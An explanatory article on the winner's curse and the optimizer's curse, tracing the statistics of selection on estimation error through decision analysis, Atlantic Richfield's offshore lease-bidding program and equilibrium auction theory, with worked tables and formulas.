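# The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse in auctions and decision analysis

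## Why the option that looks best is usually overestimated

In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it, a tendency called the winner's curse. The optimizer's curse is the same problem when someone chooses alone. A person or firm that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the winner's curse in 1971. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reported that economists had claimed to find it in book publishing, baseball contracts and corporate takeovers. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*, an article on decision analysis, the practice of ranking a firm's options by their calculated value.

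Both curses arise for the same statistical reason: anyone who chooses by estimates is also choosing partly by the errors in those estimates. This happens even when the estimators are not optimistic.

### Values, estimates and errors

Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the figure an analyst would reach for an option with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is the figure the analyst reaches in practice. In their example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when the full calculation would cost millions. The error is the estimate minus the true value, so a positive error means an overestimate.

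The true value still differs from the outcome. A well with a one-in-four chance of striking oil has a true value between that of a dry hole and that of a producing field, but drilling will result in one or the other. Smith and Winkler treat the outcome as a random draw whose average is the true value. Over many decisions, good and bad luck average out, and any remaining gap between forecasts and results comes from errors in the estimates.

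Estimates are unbiased if their errors average zero over all the options assessed, before anyone has chosen among them. Unbiased estimates can still be very inaccurate. If a geologist's estimates are 50% too high on some tracts and 50% too low on an equal number of comparable tracts, they are unbiased but unreliable for any single tract. The condition "before anyone has chosen" matters because the average error among the chosen options can be far from zero.

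In an example adapted from Smith and Winkler, two projects are each truly worth 100. Each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, and the two errors are independent. That leaves four equally likely cases: both estimates are 110, only the first is, only the second is, or both are 90. A manager who takes the project with the higher estimate gets one estimated at 110 in three of the four cases and at 90 in the other. The chosen project's estimate therefore averages 105, which is 5 more than the project is worth, while the rejected project's averages 95. The errors still average zero across both projects, but because the manager picks the higher estimate, most of the upward errors fall on the chosen project and most of the downward ones on the rejected project.

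With any number of options, one can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both have helped. Someone who has only the estimates cannot tell how much each contributed. This overestimate is called the selection effect, and it is separate from any bias in the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler proved that when the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, whatever the true values are.

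### How the overestimate grows with the number of options

Suppose that *n* options all have the same true value and that the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error. The average overestimate, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment, equals the expected largest of *n* draws from that distribution. It is proportional to the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors spread, so one column of figures covers any level of noise.

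| Number of options (*n*) | Expected error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If ten projects are equally good and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 20 million dollars, the project with the highest estimate will on average look about 31 million dollars better than it is.

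The figures come from a short argument. The largest of *n* draws lies below some level *x* only if every one of them does. If a single draw lies below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), then all *n* lie below it with probability Φ(*x*) raised to the power *n*. Take *x* to be two standard deviations. A single error stays below that level about 97.7 percent of the time, but a hundred independent errors all stay below it only about 10 percent of the time. An error that would be a surprise on any given option is close to a certainty somewhere in a list of a hundred. Averaging over all levels gives the expected largest draw as

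$$E[\max] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x*. For two options this works out at exactly 1/√π and for three at 1.5/√π, and Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact values up to five while remarking that no closed form seems to be known for general *n*. Beyond that, one computes the integral numerically, as DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, did for samples of up to a billion.

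The overestimate keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, because of the shape of the bell curve's tail. Going from one option to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61. As DasGupta and colleagues explain, the largest of *n* draws is roughly the level that one draw in *n* exceeds. A normal error exceeds two standard deviations about once in 44 draws, three about once in 740, and four about once in 31,600. Raising the expected maximum from around two standard deviations to around three therefore takes some 17 times as many options, and raising it from three to four takes more than 40 times as many again.

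A common approximation for the expected maximum is √(2 log *n*), using the natural logarithm. It grows with *n* in the right way but is too high. For 50 options it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, and for a million it is still 0.4 too high. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless *n* is "fantastically large".

The slow growth also depends on the errors being normally distributed. The largest error grows much faster if the distribution has heavier tails, which make huge errors more common. For the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case, the same article shows that the median of the largest draw grows in proportion to *n*, so with ten times as many options, the largest error is typically about ten times as big. The table is therefore a poor guide when estimates are occasionally wildly wrong.

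### When the effect is smaller

The chooser's forecast is worst when the options have equal true values. If one option is far better than the rest, it will usually rank first without help from its error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and normal errors of standard deviation one. A mistake in the simulation made the disappointment figures in their original article too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The corrected disappointment is 0.85 with no gap between the options, 0.54 with a gap of one standard deviation (the original article had 0.22), 0.21 with a gap of two, and 0.07 with a gap of three. At a gap of one, the chooser picks the truly best option 73 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by more than half a standard deviation on average.

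More precise estimates also reduce the overestimation, but they require much more data. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies the case where someone tests several statistical models on the same data and reports the score of the best. For equally good models with normally distributed scores, the inflation in the winner's average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

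Errors that the options share do not change the ranking or add to the selection effect. Suppose both estimates in the two-project example rest on the same price forecast, so they are always too high or too low together. The chosen estimate is then 110 half the time and 90 half the time, so it is right on average. Smith and Winkler expect some shared error in practice, since rival plans for developing one oil field will all use the same figure for the oil in place. Opposed errors increase the selection effect. If one estimate is too high whenever the other is too low, the chosen estimate is always 110, and the overestimate doubles from 5 to 10. This is mostly a danger with short lists, since many errors cannot all be opposed to one another. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematical paper on random graphs, notes that for large *n*, independent normal errors are about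 as bad as any normal errors of the same spread can be.

People also ask about these curses in connection with software because the curses depend on the number of options. A world model predicts what will follow from an action, whether engineers built it by hand or a program learned it from data. A planner searches over actions or plans and takes the one that its world model scores highest. It is therefore a single chooser with a very long list of options, and the scores on that list contain errors. Many machine learning algorithms also maximize noisy values when they update themselves, as *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out. The table does not apply directly to a planner, however, because plans that share most of their steps will also share most of their errors, so a list of a thousand plans may behave like a much shorter one.

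### Many bidders and one object

In an auction, different people estimate the value of the same object, and whether selection on error matters depends on what kind of value the object has. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written to explain that year's economics prize, uses dinner with a celebrity at a charity auction as an example of private values. What the dinner is worth to one guest does not depend on what it is worth to another, so outbidding the others gives a guest no reason to value it less. The contrasting example is a raw diamond, for which several dealers bid in order to cut it and resell the stones. The diamond has a common value because its resale value is the same whoever wins, though nobody knows it yet. Most auctions involve both kinds of value. For an energy company bidding on a gas field, the size of the reservoir is a common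 value, while the cost of extraction is partly private because it depends on the company's own technology.

When an item has a common value, meaning it is worth the same to every bidder, the differences between bidders' estimates are error. Thaler uses the example of drilling rights. Each company's experts produce an unbiased estimate, and the company bids somewhat less than that. Companies with high estimates still tend to outbid the others, so the lower bids do not remove the selection for high estimates.

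How much this costs the winner depends on the number of rivals. In an invented example, a tract is worth 10 million dollars, the companies' estimates are unbiased with normal errors of standard deviation 3 million, and every company bids 80 percent of its estimate, which it believes leaves a comfortable margin. With two bidders, the higher estimate averages 11.7 million and the winning bid a little under 9.4 million. The winner makes about 650,000 dollars on average, though its own estimate implied a profit of 2.3 million. With ten bidders and everything else unchanged, the highest estimate averages 14.6 million and the winning bid 11.7 million, so the winner loses an average of 1.7 million.

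Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In version 1, the strong version, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, so the winner loses money. In version 2, the weak version, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the company may still make a profit, though less than it expected when it bid. Evidence that winners made a profit would refute the strong version but not the weak one. Testing the weak version also requires knowing what the winners had expected.

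The expectation must also be the company's own, not just the figure in the geologist's report. A careful bidder knows that if it wins, its estimate was probably the highest, so it works out beforehand what the tract is likely to be worth in that case. When such a bidder wins, the report's estimate will still have been too high on average, but the bidder allowed for that in its bid and has no reason to be disappointed. Thaler therefore holds that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, and he counts evidence of it as an anomaly for economic theory.

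The highest of ten estimates of one tract is statistically the same as the highest of ten estimates of ten equally good projects, so the same row of the table applies to both. But a manager choosing among projects has all ten estimates and can see how far the highest stands out, while a bidder has only one and must guess what the other nine bidders estimated and how they will bid.

The larger difference is the effect on price. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones loses nothing by the choice, though the project will probably fall short of its estimate. Here the overestimate costs money only if another decision depends on it, such as whether to go ahead with any project at all. In an auction, the bid always depends on the estimate, so the winner pays the seller for part of its own error. An oil company at a lease sale is exposed to both curses.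 It uses its own noisy estimates to decide which tracts to pursue, and then wins mainly the ones its rivals valued less.

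## What oil companies found in their own bidding records

The first account of the winner's curse came out of one company's trouble with offshore leases. The US government sells the right to drill in the Gulf of Mexico tract by tract, through sealed bids. The highest bidder pays its bid as a cash bonus, usually before anyone has drilled on the tract. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining bought virtually everything it bid on at one of these sales. Ed Capen, a geophysicist in its research department, recalled in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, that the purchases left the company short of money for a couple of years. Management asked the researchers how to avoid repeating the experience.

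### A flawed model and too many corrections

The job went to Bill Campbell, who started from a bidding model that the operations researcher Lawrence Friedman had published in 1956. Capen recalled that Friedman's work contained an error, but not what it was. It was probably the one that Capen, Robert Clapp and Campbell described in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). They wrote that earlier modellers, whom they did not name, had used a company's own estimate as the centre of the range from which its rivals drew theirs. Howard and Matheson reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

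Suppose a tract is worth 10 million dollars and rivals' estimates scatter around that value, but the company estimates 20 million. In the flawed model, rivals' estimates scatter around 20 million, so winning with a bid of 12 million looks like a bargain that the others happened to miss. The company has probably won because its estimate was double the true value. The model's recommended bid is still below the estimate, to leave room for profit, but it is calculated as if the tract were worth the same whether the company wins or loses.

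For the next Gulf sale, Campbell used Friedman's model and cut the bids by about 30 percent. Other departments, unaware of his work, were addressing the same problem. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists lowered their estimates of the targets' size, and Capen thought the accountants might have raised the discount rate. The final bids were so low that the company bought nothing.

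Each cut might have been sensible alone, but the cuts compounded. Four successive cuts of 30 percent, for instance, reduce a value of 100 to 24. The allowance for the winner's curse should be made once, using estimates that nobody has already lowered. Hidden cuts also make the estimates less reliable for other uses. A geologist who understates the chance of finding oil to hold down a bid also misleads the people deciding whether to drill.

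### Simulating a lease sale

After correcting the error, Campbell and Clapp wrote a Monte Carlo program, which simulated a lease sale 20,000 times with random draws. It reached its final form by 1965. From 1967 the company, by then merged into Atlantic Richfield, used the program to set its offshore bids.

The simulation sets the tract's true value at 1 and draws every bidder's estimate, including the company's own, from a distribution that averages 1. The distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. Capen and colleagues chose it because geologists reach a value by multiplying uncertain quantities, such as the length and width of the reservoir, the share of oil they can recover and the profit per barrel. An error in any of these quantities therefore multiplies the estimate by some factor. With the spread the team assumed for a typical competitor,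 an estimate one standard deviation above the median is a little over twice the median.

For each likely rival, the user enters the chance that it will bid, the fraction of its own estimate that it usually bids, and how uncertain its estimate is. The user takes these figures from past sales and the judgment of the company's explorers. In each trial, the program draws which rivals bid and what they estimate, and converts the estimates into bids. It then tries 15 bids for the company, from 0.1 to 1.5 times its estimate, and records which would have won and at what profit.

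The paper works through an example in which the company estimates a tract at 10 million dollars and expects three rivals on average. Some of the results were:

| Bid as a share of own estimate | Chance of winning | Own estimate divided by true value, when it wins | Expected profit above the required return, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 2.16 | 512,000 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 1.97 | 670,000 |
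| 0.4 | 23% | 1.79 | 664,000 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.58 | 194,000 |
| 0.8 | 46% | 1.44 | −707,000 |
| 1.0 | 54% | 1.35 | −1,919,000 |

The best bid in this example is about 35 percent of the estimate. Capen remembered the company usually bidding about 30 percent of its estimate, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. Campbell's first cut was much smaller. It took 30 percent off the estimate, and bidding the remaining 70 percent would lose money in this example.

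As the third column shows, the winner's overestimate is larger at lower bid levels, because a company that bids a fifth of its estimate can usually win only if that estimate was far too high. The company gains from bidding low because it pays less for the tract. At a bid level of 0.3, the winner's estimate is almost twice the tract's value, but it pays only about 59 percent of that value.

The program takes the rivals' behaviour as given, so its advice is only as good as the user's guesses about them. It does not model what would happen if every company used it. The economist Robert Wilson had already studied that question in an equilibrium analysis that was in draft by 1966. The paper also excludes cases where the bidder could pass on the cost. For example, at a 1970 sale off Louisiana, some gas companies expected regulators to let them earn a return on their lease payments whether or not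 they found anything.

### When to bid lower

The team varied the inputs and drew bidding rules from the results. A company should bid lower when it has less information than its rivals, because they will outbid it for the good tracts and leave it the poor ones. It should also bid lower when it is less certain of its own estimate, because the winner's overestimate grows with that uncertainty. In the simulation with 12 serious bidders, the highest estimate averaged 2.5 times the true value off Louisiana and 4 times on the North Slope of Alaska, where uncertainty was greater.

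The remaining rule is to bid lower as the number of bidders rises above three. This surprises people who expect to pay more against tougher competition. The paper illustrates the rule with ten tracts, each worth 10 million dollars at a 10 percent discount rate. In this example, all the companies make unbiased estimates and bid half of what they estimate.

| Bidders per tract | Sum of the highest estimates (million dollars) | Sum of the winning bids (million dollars) | Industry's rate of return | Bid level that would return 10% |
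|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 139 | 70 | 14% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 184 | 92 | 11% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 237 | 119 | 8% | 0.42 |
| 16 | 325 | 163 | 6% | 0.31 |

One company in the example wins all ten tracts when it bids alone. With three rivals, it wins only the tract it valued at 35 million, and its return falls to about 5 percent. Its rivals win every tract it underestimated.

More rivals have two opposite effects on the best bid. A company has to bid more to win at all, but if it does win, its estimate is likely to be further off. To see which effect is stronger, the authors calculated the expected profit for a simpler distribution of estimates, the exponential, with the true value again set at 1:

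$$\text{expected profit} = \int_0^\infty (1-x)\left(1-e^{-x/c}\right)^n \frac{1}{c_0}e^{-x/c_0}\,dx$$

Here *x* is the company's bid, *n* is the number of rivals, *c* is the fraction of its estimate that each rival bids, and *c*₀ is the fraction of its own estimate that the company bids. The first factor is the profit if the bid wins, the second is the chance that all *n* rivals bid less, and the rest is the likelihood that the company makes that bid. If rivals bid half their estimates, the best *c*₀ peaks at 0.28 against two rivals and falls to 0.15 against twelve. The figures depend on the assumed distribution and on what the rivals do, but the authors found a similar pattern with lognormal estimates.

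### Evidence from the bids

Bidding a third of one's own estimate makes sense only if estimates are extremely noisy. The team could not see its rivals' estimates, so it looked at their bids. Among serious bidders for the same tract, the highest bid was commonly 5 or 10 times the lowest. For one tract off Texas in 1968, twelve companies submitted bids ranging from $400,000 to $43.5 million. Some of this spread came from differences in companies' discount rates and in how much they shaded their bids, rather than from geology. The team guessed that about half of the variance in the logarithms of the bids came from differences in the estimates.

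The 1969 North Slope sale offered a better test. Atlantic Richfield and Humble Oil were equal partners in much of their exploration and probably had essentially the same data, but they valued the tracts and bid separately. On the 55 tracts where they competed, Humble's bid ranged from 3 percent of Atlantic Richfield's to almost 17 times as much, with no visible pattern. If one company had simply used a lower discount rate, all its bids would have been higher. The scatter suggests experts can read the same seismic data very differently, although the companies may also have had other reasons for wanting different tracts.

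The winning bids in that sale totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the second bidder could have raised its bid by half and still lost. Thaler later wrote that the winning bid was at least double the second on these tracts, which overstates the original figure. If every winner had bid a third less and the other bids had stayed the same, the winners would still have won 79 percent of their tracts. The authors used these figures to answer colleagues who feared that lower bids would never win.

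Thaler points out that gaps like these do not prove that anyone overpaid. Careful bidders with noisy estimates would leave gaps too, because they cannot see each other's bids. The paper based its argument that companies had overpaid on industry studies of returns in the Gulf. It concluded that investments there had returned less than "the local credit union", excluding the years before 1950, when leases were cheap. The authors thought bad luck was unlikely to explain such poor returns for a whole industry over so many tracts.

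Shared optimism is harder to rule out as an explanation for the poor returns. If every company's geologists had expected too much oil in the Gulf, returns would have been poor even without a selection effect. The authors assumed that estimates were right on average. They had compared their reserve estimates with a partner's and found that neither company's tended to be higher, but both could have been too high. They also had no comparison group, such as similar leases acquired without competitive bidding. And in 1971 the results from many Gulf leases were not yet known. Economists who later calculated the profits lease by lease disagreed about whether the winners had lost money.

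### Why the company published

Atlantic Richfield would also benefit if its competitors believed the paper. If every company bid less, the industry would get the same leases for less money, at the government's expense. Capen recalled that the lawyers and some managers did not want to reveal the company's strategy, while the researchers wanted to tell everyone. The vice president for research recognized the plan as "legalized collusion". When Capen presented the work to petroleum engineers in 1970, he asked an audience of 600 to guess his weight to show them how much their estimates differed.

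This interest does not undermine the bid figures, which were published and which anyone could check. Claims about the method's success are harder to verify. According to Capen, it saved the company about 300 million dollars in one sale and gave reasonable projections of how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend. Good projections suggest that the program modelled rivals' bids well, but they do not show that the leases the company won earned more than others would have.

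Capen said many managers disliked the strategy because they would rather buy leases than maximize profit. The results of a sale might take five or ten years to appear, and by then the people who had overbid had moved to other jobs.

### Bidding gaps in recent sales

Wide gaps between the top two bids were still common decades later. In *Winner's curse*, Walls studied deepwater sales in the central Gulf from 2000 to 2018. From 2010 on, when a block (the modern term for a tract) drew at least two bids, the winning bid was on average more than double the next one. The largest gap was 126 million dollars, when the Norwegian company Statoil won a block in 2012. Walls also describes the traditional way to set a bid, which is to maximize the chance of winning times the difference between the company's estimate of the block's value and its bid. For one block with an estimated value of 30 million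 dollars, the best bid by this method is 4.2 million. The method does not correct for the winner's estimate being too high, the problem that Atlantic's researchers had dealt with by 1965.

The official totals for the 2025 and 2026 Gulf sales come from the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Big Beautiful Gulf 1 (BBG1) Oil & Gas Lease Sale* and *Big Beautiful Gulf 2 (BBG2) Oil & Gas Lease Sale* and, for the August 2026 sale, from PortNews' *US Gulf lease sale rebounds to $82.7m*. The last column is calculated by subtraction, since every contested block must have drawn at least one extra bid.

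| Sale | Blocks receiving bids | Bids | High bids (million dollars) | All bids (million dollars) | Contested blocks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 181 | 219 | 300.4 | 371.9 | 38 |
| March 2026 | 25 | 38 | 47.0 | 69.8 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 59 | 69 | 82.7 | 99.5 | 10 |

At least 143 of the December winners and 49 of the August winners had no rival, so those blocks have no second bid to compare. The totals do not show whether wide gaps are still typical on the contested blocks, but they do limit how wide the gap could have been on Keathley Canyon 258. That block drew four bids in August totaling 18.8 million dollars. The winner bid 7.51 million, and the other three averaged just under 3.8 million, so the winning bid was at most about double the second-highest.

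The government's valuations can also differ greatly from the bids. In March it valued Keathley Canyon 828 at 24 million dollars and rejected the only bid, of 1.1 million, according to *Lease Sale BBG2 decision matrix* (2026), a post on the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy. This is an extreme case, and the government rejected only two of the 25 high bids. The bidder may also have thought the block was worth much more than it offered, since a company that expects no competition has reason to bid well below its estimate.

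Capen and colleagues admitted that they had no good way to account for companies that did not bid. A company might stay away because it thought a tract worthless, had no interest, or had run out of money. If other companies stayed away because their estimates were low, a lone bidder may have overestimated the tract just as badly as the winner of a contested auction.

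## Auction theory: how much a bidder should discount for winning

Atlantic Richfield's program assumed that rivals' bidding habits were fixed, so its advice would be out of date once they learned to cut their own bids too. Economists therefore look for equilibrium bidding, in which no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. Robert Wilson published the first analysis of this kind for an object of common value in *Competitive Bidding with Disparate Information* (1969).

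In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2021) recalled that the idea came from a case study of an offshore lease sale. William Vickrey's 1961 auction theory had dealt only with private values, but the companies in the case study were bidding for an unknown amount of oil.

### One value and several estimates

In Wilson's mineral-rights model, companies submit sealed bids for a tract with a common value. Before bidding, each company receives a private signal, such as its geologists' estimate, which tends to be higher when the tract is worth more.

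Wilson also assumed that the signals are independent given the value. Two companies' estimates still tend to be high or low together, because both depend on the oil in the ground, but one company's error doesn't help predict another's. This assumption would fail if companies bought the same seismic survey, and a discount for winning would not correct the error they shared.

Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, use a version of the model with simple arithmetic. Suppose that a tract is equally likely to be worth any amount from $50 million to $250 million, and that each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within *e* of the true value, where *e* is $12 million. If the tract is worth $100 million, the signals lie between $88 million and $112 million. The bidders know *e* and both distributions, but not the tract's value. A bidder with a signal of $110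 million can work out that the tract is worth between $98 million and $122 million, with an average of $110 million, so the signal is an unbiased estimate.

### Why winning changes the estimate

Suppose four bidders use the same strategy and each bids more the higher its signal, so the bidder with the highest signal wins. Before the auction, values of 100 and 120 are equally likely for a bidder with a signal of 110. If the tract is worth 100, a signal of 110 is higher than a given rival's signal 92 percent of the time and higher than all three rivals' signals 77 percent of the time. If the tract is worth 120, signals lie between 108 and 132, so a signal of 110 beats a given rival's 8 percent of the time and all three only about once in 1,700 auctions. So if this bidder wins, a value of 100 is 1,331 times as likely as a value of 120.

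The full correction applies the same reasoning to every possible value. For a bidder with signal *x* facing *n* − 1 rivals, the chance that all the rivals have lower signals when the value is *v* is ((*x* − *v* + *e*)/2*e*) raised to the power *n* − 1. Weighting each value by that chance gives the expected value of the tract if the bidder wins:

$$E[v \mid x,\ \text{win}] = \frac{\int_{x-e}^{x+e} v\left(\frac{x-v+e}{2e}\right)^{n-1}dv}{\int_{x-e}^{x+e}\left(\frac{x-v+e}{2e}\right)^{n-1}dv} = x - \frac{n-1}{n+1}\,e.$$

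A signal of 110 therefore implies a value of 102.8 if it beats three rivals, and 101 if it beats six.

Starting from the true value of 100 gives the same correction. On average, *n* random points divide an interval into *n* + 1 equal parts. The highest of four signals between 88 and 112 therefore averages 107.2, four-fifths of the way up, and the highest of seven averages 109, seven-eighths of the way up. The winner's signal is too high by an average of 7.2 with four bidders and 9 with seven. It can still be too low, because all four signals fall below the true value in one auction out of 16, and all seven do in one out of 128.

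The bidder has to make this correction before it knows whether it will win. It pays nothing if it loses, so it should base its bid only on what the tract is worth if it wins.

### The equilibrium bid

With a signal of 110 and three rivals, a bid of 102.8 would break even on average. Kagel and Levin point out that a bidder therefore has a reason to bid a little less. It would lose some tracts on which it expected to earn nothing, but it would make a profit on the ones it still won. How much less it should bid depends on what its rivals do. The table shows the results for a bidder with a signal of 110 if each of its three rivals bids 12 less than its own signal.

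| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected value if it wins | Expected profit if it wins | Expected profit per auction entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 12% | 102.0 | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| 96 | 18% | 102.4 | 6.4 | 1.13 |
| 98 | 25% | 102.8 | 4.8 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 33% | 103.3 | 3.3 | 1.12 |
| 102 | 42% | 104.1 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| 104 | 50% | 104.9 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 73% | 107.2 | −2.8 | −2.03 |

The best bid is 98, which is also 12 less than the bidder's signal. A discount of 12 is also best for any other signal that is not close to the ends of the range, so four bidders who each take 12 off their signals are in equilibrium. As in Atlantic Richfield's simulation, a low bid wins only when the estimate was especially far off. The lower price makes up for this until the bid reaches 98, but below 98 the bidder loses too many profitable tracts.

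Near the bottom of the range the bid is slightly different, and finding the exact formula takes one more step. A small increase in a bid changes who wins only when the best rival has bid almost exactly the same amount. In equilibrium, that rival has the same signal, *x*, and the tract is then worth *x* − *e* + 2*e*/*n* on average. The gain from winning such tracts has to balance the cost of paying slightly more for every tract the bidder would have won anyway. If *b*(*x*) is the bid for signal *x* and *b*′(*x*) is its slope, this condition becomes

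$$b'(x) = \frac{n}{2e}\left[x - e + \frac{2e}{n} - b(x)\right].$$

The rule *b*(*x*) = *x* − *e* satisfies the equation, since its slope is 1 and the bracket equals 2*e*/*n*. The full solution, which Kagel and Levin give for bidders who care only about average profit, has an additional term:

$$b(x) = x - e + \frac{2e}{n+1}\exp\left[-\frac{n}{2e}\bigl(x - (L + e)\bigr)\right],$$

where *L* is the lowest value the tract could have, here 50. Bidders with signals near the bottom know that the tract cannot be worth less than 50, so they do not need the full discount. The formula holds for signals from 62 to 238. With four bidders, the extra term adds 4.8 to the bid at a signal of 62, 0.65 at 74 and less than 0.002 at 110. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to “Level-k Auctions”*, derived the same formula separately. They had believed that Kagel and Levin's version contained a minor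 error, until Kagel, Levin and a colleague showed them that the error was in their own calculations.

For a tract worth 100, the winning signal averages 107.2 and the winning bid averages 95.2. The winner's geologists overestimate its value by 7.2 on average, but the company still makes an average profit of 4.8. In general, the winner's expected profit is 2*e*/(*n* + 1).

These winners never lose money, because no signal is more than 12 above the true value. If the errors followed a bell curve instead of having a fixed limit, some winners would lose money even in equilibrium. Winners would still not lose on average, because a bidder that expected a loss could do better by staying out.

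Economists disagree about what "winner's curse" means. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use it for the gap between the winner's signal and the value the winner should expect after winning, here 7.2, even when the bidder has allowed for that gap. Experimenters usually mean the failure to allow for it. Thaler used the term in this second sense when he held that rational bidders cannot suffer from the winner's curse.

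### The two effects of more rivals

With seven bidders instead of four, the equilibrium bid is still the signal minus 12. The part of the discount that corrects the estimate rises from 7.2 to 9, and the part left as profit falls from 4.8 to 3. Winning against more bidders implies a larger overestimate, which lowers bids by 1.8, but the stronger competition raises them by the same amount.

Bidders who know how their rivals will bid but learn nothing about the tract from beating them respond only to competition. Crawford and Iriberri calculate that, away from the bottom of the range, such "fully cursed" bidders bid 2*e*/*n* less than their signals, so they shade less as more rivals join. The table compares them with equilibrium bidders, again with *e* at 12 million dollars.

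| Bidders | Average error of the highest signal | Winner's average profit in equilibrium | Discount by fully cursed bidders | Winner's average profit if all are fully cursed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −9.7 |

With two bidders, the mistake does not change the bid, though the winner expects a profit of 12 and makes 8. With three, the winner expects 8 and makes 2. Both are examples of the weak version of the curse. With four or more bidders, the same mistake produces the strong version, in which the winner loses money on average. A company could therefore do well for years on tracts with few bidders and then lose heavily on popular ones without changing its method.

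A second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, isolates the effect of the bad news. Shading no longer lowers the price the winner pays, so a bidder has to correct only for what it learns about the value from winning. Its equilibrium bid is *x* − *e* + 2*e*/*n*, which is 6 below the signal with four bidders and 8.6 below with seven, so bids fall as rivals join.

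Capen and colleagues advised bidding lower against more than a few rivals, but they made different assumptions about the errors and assumed that rivals did not adjust their bids. Their rule does not always hold, because the sealed bid in the uniform example stays the same as the number of rivals grows. Still, neither calculation is a reason for a company to bid closer to its estimate against six rivals than against three, as it would if it considered only the competition.

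How much bidders discount also matters to the seller. Milgrom and Weber showed in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (1982) that a seller can raise the expected price by publishing expert appraisals, and that open ascending bidding brings higher prices on average than sealed bids when bidders are risk-neutral.

### When one bidder knows more

So far, all the bidders have had equally good information, but a company that has already drilled next door may know far more about a tract than its rivals. Wilson analysed an extreme case in 1967, in which one bidder knows the value exactly and the other has only a rough estimate. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber (1983), in *Competitive bidding and proprietary information*, worked out the equilibrium for one informed bidder and any number of rivals who have only public information. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study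 of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, restate this result and explain why the uninformed bidders' behaviour has to be unpredictable.

Suppose that everyone knows a tract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and one company, the insider, knows the exact value. Outsiders still have a reason to bid. If they all stayed away, the insider could bid the minimum price, and an outsider could profit by bidding slightly more.

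A predictable bid is no better. If the insider knows that an outsider will bid 25, it will bid just over 25 for any tract worth more than that and leave the rest. The outsider then wins only tracts worth less than 25. These are worth 12.5 on average, so it loses 12.5 on average each time it wins.

In equilibrium, the outsider bids a random amount from 0 to 50, with every amount equally likely. The insider's best response is to bid half of what the tract is worth. A lower bid would save money but lose valuable tracts too often. An outsider who bids 25 then wins only when the tract is worth less than 50. Such tracts are worth 25 on average, so the outsider breaks even. The same is true of any other bid up to 50, so the outsider is willing to randomise. The insider makes an average profit of 16.7 per auction, counting those it loses.

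Adding outsiders does not change the overall outcome in this model. The insider cares only about the highest bid against it, and in equilibrium that bid has the same distribution whether one outsider or ten take part, because each outsider bids less often or less aggressively when there are more of them. In the example, the insider wins half the time. If the seller sets a minimum price above zero, the insider wins more than half of the tracts that receive a bid.

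The insider's bid also depends on what the outsiders believe, even though the insider already knows everything they know. If public information puts a tract's value between 0 and 100, an insider who knows the tract is worth 80 bids 40. If a public report raised the bottom of the range to 50, the insider would bid 65 for the same tract, because the outsiders would bid more.

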